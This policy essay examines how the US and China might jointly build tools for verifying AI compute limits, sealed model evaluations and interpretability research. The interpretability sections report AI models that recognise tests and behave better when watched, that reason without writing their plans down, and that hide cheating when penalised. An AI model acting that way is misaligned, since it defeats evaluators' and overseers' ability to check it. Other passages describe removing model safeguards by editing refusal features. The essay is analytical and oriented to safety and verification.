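If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to believe the other's evidence of compliance. A verification tool that only one side trusted would be nearly useless. Verification is therefore one of the few areas where the two countries have a reason to do the research together as well as exchange results. Either country could publish incident reports, by contrast, without the other's help. Bucknall and colleagues also count verification among the less risky areas for joint work.

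### What inspectors would have to find out

Suppose the two governments agree that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations must pass a safety test. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to impose extra obligations. The operator of a Chinese data centre would then have to show American inspectors how much computing its chips did, how much of that was training, and that the model it submitted for testing was the one it had trained.

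Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing an operator declares took place as described and followed the rules, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so most universities and small companies would not be inspected.

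### Accounting for chips and training runs

One approach resembles a financial audit. Say the data centre has 20,000 chips, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares that it spent 4 million on training a model and 9 million on answering users' requests, and that the chips were idle for the other 1.4 million. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the totals are:

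- declared training: about 5.8 × 10^24 operations
- declared training plus the idle time: about 7.8 × 10^24
- answering users: about 1.3 × 10^25

The idle time doesn't matter much, because the training run would have stayed within the limit even if every idle chip had secretly joined it. But the inspectors need to check that the operator actually used the 9 million chip-hours to answer users.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how they could do this. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the inspectors have parts of some jobs run again in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match the records, the jobs took place as declared. A random sample is enough. When a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks will find at least one false record is:

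1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. Someone hiding a large training run would have to falsify many more. If a tenth of the records were false, 30 checks would give about the same chance of exposure.

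Parts of this system are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that inspectors could already visit data centres and monitor their power use. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training.

It should soon be possible to check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using location checks to enforce American export controls first, as a trial for later international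 agreements. China might not welcome this trial, because its purpose would be to keep chips out of China.

Finding hidden data centres is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It concedes that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment closely enough, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

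### Chips that report their own use

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves kept reliable records. IFP, an American think tank, compares this with the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage.

A chip can do something similar through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its control software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then records what it runs and signs the record with the key, so that an inspector can detect any later change to the record.

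Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key and can sign reports about its software. It also counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner might be able to tamper with them. According to Ansari, the protected mode on current chips does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

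Commercial versions of this technology already allow useful checks. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on everyone's private data, and then saw only the results. Harack thinks the method is good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries that would be using it to check each other.

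### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography offers a way to check a claim without trusting the chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for claims about a trained language model:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how the model responds to dangerous requests.
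2. The developer sends the auditor a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't switch to different weights without the auditor noticing.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them.
4. The developer runs the model and returns its score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
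5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or the training data.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. Those times are for separate components, and the most advanced models are much larger.

Proving how a developer trained a model takes far more computation than proving what the finished model does. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition model. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a much faster way to prove later training that changes only a small part of a model. It needed 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly two to four days for 10,000 steps.

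A proof about one model also doesn't show that the developer has no others. In the example, the Chinese company could prove that its declared model was safe while training a second one in secret, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

Ansari rates secure on-chip meters and proofs of training as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could evade the technical methods until research progresses substantially. They think protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff would take much less preparation, though nobody knows how well either would work against a state that chose loyal employees.

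Engineers have begun to test verification methods. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running jobs on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish the results, including failures. Fortune (2026) reported that staff at the leading AI laboratories asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

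### How verification does on the tests

Verification research usually adds little to AI capabilities, because it produces ways to check claims that a developer has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model.

Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for some formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a system behaves. It can reveal properties that the system's own developers didn't know about, and a rival might be able to exploit them. The two sides can avoid most of this danger by checking only facts that both already know. Formal methods can't yet handle language models, so for now the problem is mostly hypothetical.

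The shared interest is less direct than with a method for preventing accidents. A meter that counts operations doesn't make any model safer, so it helps only if it lets governments accept limits they would otherwise reject for fear of being cheated. US Vice President JD Vance expressed a similar fear in 2025 when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. If the two countries never agree on any limits, much of the research will have been a precaution that went unused.

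How verification affects relative power depends on the mechanism. Liang and colleagues, who work in China and Singapore, published their proof method openly, so American and Chinese auditors can both use it. Chips that report on themselves are more sensitive because American companies design the chips that Chinese developers most want. Some proposals would also let an outside authority slow such chips down or switch them off, so China would have good reason to prefer verification tools that can't do this. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

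A tool that passes these tests still has to win the trust of both governments. If American engineers built it alone, Chinese officials would wonder whether it had hidden functions. Building it together from the start would let each side's engineers examine every part and help the tool work with both countries' equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping arms control agreements progress.

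### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Inspections can also make a country less secure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information may help a rival plan an attack. If catching cheats requires a level of openness *d*, and a state can safely allow no more than *s*, it can accept an agreement only when:

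d ≤ s

An American inspector looking for a secret training run might want to walk through a Chinese data centre and read its logs. The inspector would also see how the operator had connected the chips and what security systems protected them, which could help American hackers or saboteurs. Even designing the monitoring equipment together could require engineers to explain sensitive details of their hardware.

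Verification research can make agreement possible by lowering *d*. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons coming from their warheads, so inspectors didn't have to take a warhead apart. The paper warns that AI has no comparable measurement. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether the model inside is dangerous.

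The Open Skies Treaty dealt with the problem by limiting what the instruments could record. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

For a data centre, the equivalent might be a meter that reports one figure for power use every hour. The operator would reveal very little, but the inspectors might not learn enough, since they can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. More frequent readings would reveal more about the work, including details the operator wanted to keep secret. Limiting the resolution therefore works only if some setting gives the inspectors enough information without exposing too much of the operator's work. A monitoring computer is also harder to certify than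 a camera, because hidden software could make it collect more than the two sides agreed.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a monitoring device to get round this last difficulty. It would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world, compute short fingerprints of the data passing through, and send the inspectors only the fingerprints. If the inspectors questioned one, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where a program would check it without showing it to the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that no other information was leaving. Each side could also check the parts the other supplied, and neither would have to trust the other's processors.

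Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device also has a serious gap: an operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case they calculated, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a very large data centre this way in under three days. The gap would shrink if inspectors could reproduce a model's answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes this possible for one of its most advanced models, apparently with little loss of speed.

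### Flaws that a partner could plant

A Chinese or American engineer working on a joint tool could hide a flaw in it that would let their own country appear to comply while breaking the rules. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor" and suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards, known as bug bounties, to anyone who finds a flaw.

Open development suits software and cryptographic methods, because experts in any country can examine the code and publishing it reveals few secrets. But bug bounties may not attract the people who matter most, because an intelligence agency that found a way to cheat would probably value it far more than any reward and keep quiet. Publication can also help cheats, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders". Keeping the tool secret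 would not solve this if the two countries built it together, because the most likely evaders would already know how it worked.

Chips are harder to check than software. Engineers can publish a chip's design, but a factory could still make something slightly different. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of detecting tampering from design through to production and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. A flaw in the chip itself may also last as long as the chip does, whereas an update can fix a software flaw. It therefore seems safer for each side to supply and watch its own parts, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, than for everybody to trust one chip. Harack suggests doing the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, but the two sides would still have to agree on who builds it and whose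 chips it uses.

### Have the two countries started?

In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a verification tool that American and Chinese researchers had built or tested together. The closest thing to joint work is a policy paper by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). The researchers consider how to turn AI governance goals into specific claims that each country could check, and how to do verification research that both would trust. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on what to study. However, the researchers say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

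*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear arms control that technical work should start now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely. It proposes an exchange between verification experts. The first experiment could be small. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one monitoring device and one server for checking the results would be enough for a realistic demonstration. If the researchers used ordinary commercial chips and an open-weight model, neither country would have to let the other into a real data centre.

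## Can evaluation methods be shared without the dangerous findings?

Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation a harder area for cooperation than verification, but they don't advise rivals to avoid cooperating on it. It is harder because an evaluation can uncover something nobody knew, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

Some parts of an evaluation are much more dangerous to share than others. It helps to separate five layers:

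- the software that runs the test and records the answers
- the statistics and experimental design
- the tasks
- elicitation, or drawing out the model's best performance
- the results

The United States and China could start by exchanging software and design while they decide what to do about the rest.

### What each layer gives away

Test software sends questions to a model, collects its answers and passes them to a scorer. Two examples are Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both can be shared without dangerous questions, which users can add themselves. Bucknall and colleagues note that such software could also help researchers build stronger models, but the extra help may be minimal because so much similar software already exists. As with verification tools, publishing the code makes a hidden back door easier to find.

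Statistics and experimental design cover questions such as how many times to repeat a test, how to divide participants into groups, and how to stop scorers from favouring one group. The answers are the same whether the test is about a dangerous subject, such as pathogens, or a harmless one, such as poetry. Sharing them also benefits both countries, because a badly designed Chinese test could miss a danger that later reaches Americans.

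Evaluation tasks are riskier to share because a question about a dangerous subject often comes with a correct answer for scoring. A large collection of these questions could serve as both a manual and a training target.

Even harmless test questions lose their value once they leak, because a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

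Developers can also cheat on purpose. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

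Elicitation is the layer most likely to make a rival's models more capable. Testers need it because a model that fails a badly worded task may succeed when the wording is better. For example, researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues report that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in, so it has improved products as well as tests.

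Other elicitation methods include giving a model tools, removing its tendency to refuse requests, and slightly altering its weights. Anyone who learns a method that works on many models can immediately use it on any open-weight model they have already downloaded. Yet Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluation reports describe how the testers elicited the model's behaviour, since readers can't otherwise judge the result. Following that advice in full would reveal the elicitation methods, which are the part of an evaluation that governments have most reason to protect.

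The danger of sharing results depends largely on how detailed they are. "This model crossed our danger threshold in biology" is a useful warning to other developers, although it also reveals how capable the model is. A breakdown of where the model helped most would be far more useful to a terrorist.

### A trial with 153 novices

A trial from 2025 shows how researchers can publish most of a sensitive evaluation. By then, AI models were beating experts on many written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew how much such models would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

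Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without scientific guidance on five tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to make a virus.

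Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. Luck mattered a great deal with so few successes, since two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a modest one or show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

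Hong and colleagues published nearly all their software and design. Anyone can download the program that assigned people to groups, the analysis code, and the statistical plan that the researchers registered before they learned who was in which group. A Chinese laboratory could use the same design to test Chinese models.

The researchers also published each task's goal and standard for success. This would be risky in a trial that used dangerous organisms, but they had chosen low-risk materials and made sure that the tasks didn't build on one another biologically. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it.

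The researchers shared less about elicitation. They recorded participants' chats with the AI models, but the paper doesn't list the transcripts among its available data and code. The transcripts would show which questions got correct answers, so they could help someone looking for dangerous advice. The paper instead summarizes how participants used the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The models gave usable instructions for one core task but often made mistakes on another. Other testers can learn from this summary, without seeing anyone's prompts, that their participants may need more training.

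The published results include the success rate for each task and progress through its steps. They revealed little dangerous information because the models helped only modestly. If AI had made one difficult step five times easier, the same results would have shown exactly which step to use it for.

Publication also helped experts agree about the danger. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After they saw the real results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Shared results might also help American and Chinese officials agree on how dangerous a model is.

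### Testing a model without showing the questions

Evaluators can keep their tasks secret and release only the scores. This is easy with an open-weight model, because they can download it and run the test on their own computers. With a closed model, they normally have to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to record them, but the evaluators can't check. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 and held back their most secret set.

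A third party could receive both the model and the questions, run the test and report the score. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement, along with a version that replaces the third party with secure hardware. American and Chinese companies would struggle to find a third party they both trust with the weights of their best models, so the hardware version looks more promising.

Trask and colleagues tried it in a pilot reported in November 2026. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The test works like this:

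1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed record of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check that record.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the test. Either side can hide sensitive parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved operations that can't send data out.
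5. The enclave runs the test and releases the score to whichever side the two have agreed on, or to both.

The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The questions came from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and no model had been exposed to them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's 2024 demonstration with the UK institute and Anthropic had used GPT-2, an old model, and only five questions.

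*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the method slows a small model by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. But the most advanced models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to such clusters.

For rival states, trust is a bigger obstacle than cost. Information in the enclave stays secret only if the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude to break the enclave's security, and the cloud company must also protect the chips from physical tampering. In the pilot, Nvidia and Intel supplied the secure hardware, while Google ran the cloud, owned the model and helped verify the signed record. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which the evaluators accepted. Beijing probably wouldn't trust this arrangement with a Chinese model or secret test, since all three companies are American, and Washington would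 object just as strongly to Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

Still, being able to choose who sees the score could be very useful. An American institute could supply secret questions, and a Chinese company could learn its own model's score without the institute seeing it. This would avoid the kind of disclosure that worried Guest and Williams.

However, the company would have to accept a limit on the number of attempts. Trask and colleagues cite the case of a leading laboratory that entered 27 private versions of a model in a public ranking and published the best score. Suppose 27 versions each take a 400-question test, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 55% on average, although no version is better than the others. A company could test many versions in the same way and report the result for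 the one that looks least dangerous.

### Who tests whose models

Governments that trust each other already test models together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, has run a pilot exercise using the evaluation tools Inspect and Moonshot. China was not among the network's founding members.

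The United States tests Chinese models without China's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was able to download DeepSeek V4 Pro's open weights and test the model without having to show the company its questions. To test a closed American model, Chinese testers have to send their questions to an American company, if it lets them use the model at all. Washington can therefore examine Chinese models more closely than Beijing can examine American ones, and China might gain more than the United States from a sealed test that both trusted.

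Chinese testers have also adopted Western methods without any exchange between governments. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, released a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the framework prescribes two public tests for biological risk, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. US researchers led the development of both.

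Public tests like these are becoming less informative about the newest models. As METR explains, developers could once cite a model's poor score on biology tests as evidence that it was not very dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, but a high score does not show how much they would help a real person. Chinese developers can easily get the older tests but may lack the newer, more informative private ones. The design of the novice trial is already public and could help fill this gap.

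Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly Chinese companies test their models, because a company may run tests without publishing the results. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before release, and five more signed an updated pledge in 2025. But Zhang and colleagues say that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for abilities such as copying themselves and did not publish the results.

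Some Chinese results are public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers in 2025 and rated two as high risk. Other countries can learn from a published rating like this that there is a problem without receiving the test.

### When the method gives away the finding

Critics can object that these layers can't be fully separated. A test for a very specific ability may suggest that an American model has it, and the standard for success shows which result the testers consider dangerous. With elicitation, the method may itself be the finding, because someone who receives a prompt that makes a model reveal dangerous knowledge learns both that the model has the knowledge and how to get it.

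Results are also less convincing when the methods behind them are kept secret. METR argues that trials need transparent methods so that policymakers can interpret the results accurately. Suppose American officials told Beijing that a type of model was too dangerous to release but refused to explain how they knew. Chinese officials who already suspect that safety talks are meant to slow China down would have little reason to believe the warning.

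Hong and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using harmless tasks, but this made the trial less realistic. Participants didn't have to obtain their own materials or equipment, or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the results can't show whether a beginner could carry out a real project from start to finish.

This compromise may not work for other dangers. METR wants future trials to examine whether AI helps teams of experts design new kinds of weapon, and expects those trials to need stricter oversight. A harmless task can test whether a beginner has learned basic laboratory skills, but a harmless substitute for designing a new weapon is much harder to find. Researchers might therefore have to keep even the tasks and detailed results of these trials secret.

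### The danger of saying nothing

Withholding a finding can also be dangerous. Suppose an American company discovers that its newest closed model gives beginners real help with biological weapons. It blocks such requests on its own servers and tells nobody. Eight months later, a Chinese company builds a model with the same ability. It runs the public tests, sees scores much like those of earlier models, and releases the weights, which it can't take back.

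The scenario is plausible. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their models, and that others were about to release similarly capable models with open weights. They thought a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

A careful trial by the Chinese company might come too late. The novice trial lasted eight weeks, but METR says setting it up and running it took four people more than a year of full-time work. Four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. It accepts that this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do with weights people have already downloaded.

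In the example, the American company's lead gives it eight months to pass on a warning. The company could name the general type of harm, say how serious the result was, and urge other developers to test for it before releasing weights. It wouldn't need to include the tasks or any prompts. Agreed risk thresholds would help by giving both sides the same definition of "serious". Bengio and colleagues write that even competitors may find it in their interest to share such thresholds.

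The warning would reveal something about American capabilities, but much of this will probably be apparent from the models within months anyway. A more serious weakness is that the Chinese company might test its model with poor elicitation and wrongly conclude that it was safe. It would need better knowledge of elicitation, which the American company had most reason to withhold.

A sealed test might solve this problem. The American evaluator could put its elicitation methods in the hidden part of its code, run them on the Chinese model inside an enclave, and let the Chinese company see only the score. But the two countries would first have to find chips and a host that both trusted. Until they do, American officials who learn of a severe danger may have to either teach a Chinese developer some of their elicitation methods or rely on the developer to find the danger with its own methods.

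## Is interpretability research safe to share?

An evaluation measures how a model behaves during a test, but a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so even a developer with excellent test tasks and elicitation methods can miss a danger. Interpretability researchers instead study the model's internal workings. Their methods could help a Chinese developer find problems that no test would reveal, but knowing how models work also helps people build and alter them.

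### How researchers read and change a model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer then changes in turn. Particular patterns in the activations, called features, stand for concepts. A feature is often a direction, and the further the activations point in that direction, the more active the concept is.

Interpretability researchers look for features, trace how one activates another, and change them to see how the output changes. The online notes *mech interp* recount an example from Anthropic in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. The Texas feature had therefore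 helped cause the original answer.

Newer tools translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic built from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in words.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
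3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

This only works if a description contains a lot of information. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

### Checking for hidden aims

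A model with hidden aims might lie when asked about them. Interpretability could let a government or developer check for such aims without relying on the model's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims. AI agents with the translation tool investigated the model more successfully than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Not needing that data would matter between rivals, since a Chinese company is unlikely to show it to American inspectors.

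Such checks are increasingly needed because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer that follows the advice against penalising written reasoning may still miss a plan that the model never writes down.

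A Chinese company can check its own model with just the interpretability method. American inspectors would also need the model's weights, or at least its activations. If the model is closed, giving them that access would require something like the sealed enclave that Trask and colleagues tested.

Researchers disagree about how much these checks can find. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. For example, researchers had long puzzled over a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings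 of leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If Hilton is roughly right, a check that finds no hidden aims is weak evidence that a model has none.

### Did interpretability lead to more efficient designs?

RAND credited interpretability with efficient designs but didn't name them. It probably meant H3 and Hyena, published in 2022 and 2023.

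Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but they were worse than Transformers at predicting language.

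Interpretability researchers found "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. If a story has introduced "Captain Ferreira", an induction head helps the model continue the next "Captain" with "Ferreira". In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small exercises based on this ability to find out what state-space models lacked. In one, a model had to recall the symbol that followed a special marker. Attention always succeeded, while Gated State Spaces, an existing design, was right 6.8% of the time. The researchers then built a new design, H3, to remember and compare symbols, and it scored 100% on the same exercise.

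The designs were also tested on ordinary text. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower is better. A Transformer of similar size scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than the older design. But both designs beat the Transformer once they included two attention layers, and H3's advantage over the older design shrank to 0.2 points. Most of the combined model's success therefore seems to have come from mixing two kinds of layer, which also worked with the older design.

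*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) built on H3, using a larger set of exercises based on interpretability research. Its model, Hyena, matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation. That saving would let 1,000 chips do the work of 1,250. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, Hyena's replacement for attention ran 100 times faster than an efficient version of attention.

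Interpretability helped H3's designers decide which abilities to aim for, but they drew on other work too. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on associative recall, the ability to remember which items belong together, back to 1969, and other researchers were already using it to test neural networks in 2014. H3's designers also borrowed ideas from a form of attention that needs less compute, and much of H3's speed came from the state-space approach and better use of the hardware. The exercises were still a useful guide. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) cites research showing that designs that are better at associative recall are also better at copying patterns in ordinary language.

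In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a 2023 online discussion, one participant knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had improved the best models. That may have changed, because companies have since released much larger models that mix attention with state-space layers. It is hard to say how much the discovery of induction heads, an interpretability finding, contributed to those models.

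The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts, of Stanford University, credits studies of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Some of these studies examined "attention sinks", pieces of text that attract a lot of attention even when they mean little. Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, and on that broad definition the field has contributed a great deal to AI capability. Safety researchers' own work seems to have made a real but modest contribution, at least in H3 and Hyena.

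Better designs can also make models easier to understand. Cammarata found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of the old image model. After ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

### From inspection to better training

Developers can use interpretability to improve the training of the models they already have, without needing a new design. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. In 2026 Anthropic used its translation tool to study the same question in Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey now wants to use interpretability to catch bad behaviour during training and to predict how training will change a model's aims.

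A developer could use the same tools to find out why a model performs poorly. If the tools showed that a model solved mathematics problems by guessing from the layout of the question, the developer could add training examples where that guessing fails. The model would become more trustworthy and better at mathematics.

The developer could also use features directly in training, for example by rewarding a model when a feature linked to honesty is active. In a 2023 debate, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Nanda expected combining interpretability with RLHF to improve both alignment and capability, but warned that it might break the interpretability tools or make failures harder to see. The model could learn to activate the "honesty" feature while still misleading people, much as models learned to hide cheating when developers penalised their written reasoning. A warning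 about this would be worth sharing with a rival, because it would protect a safety tool without making models more capable.

Companies value this knowledge. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The interest apparently began with a safety problem, but a method worth billions to one AI company could also be valuable to its Chinese competitors.

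### Removing safeguards

Researchers can use features inside a model to make it safer, but others can use them to remove its safeguards. Someone who knew which internal activity made a model refuse dangerous requests could try to weaken that activity. A government could similarly make a model suppress or promote political ideas.

These edits require access to the model's internals, so they threaten open-weight models much more than closed ones. People can already remove many safeguards from open models by retraining them. A new interpretability result adds to the danger mainly if it makes removal much easier or defeats a safeguard that survives retraining. Researchers could publish a general method for finding features and withhold the details of which ones protect a particular open model. The developer would need those details to repair the weakness, so the researchers could send them privately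 before anyone else found the same features.

### Should researchers publish?

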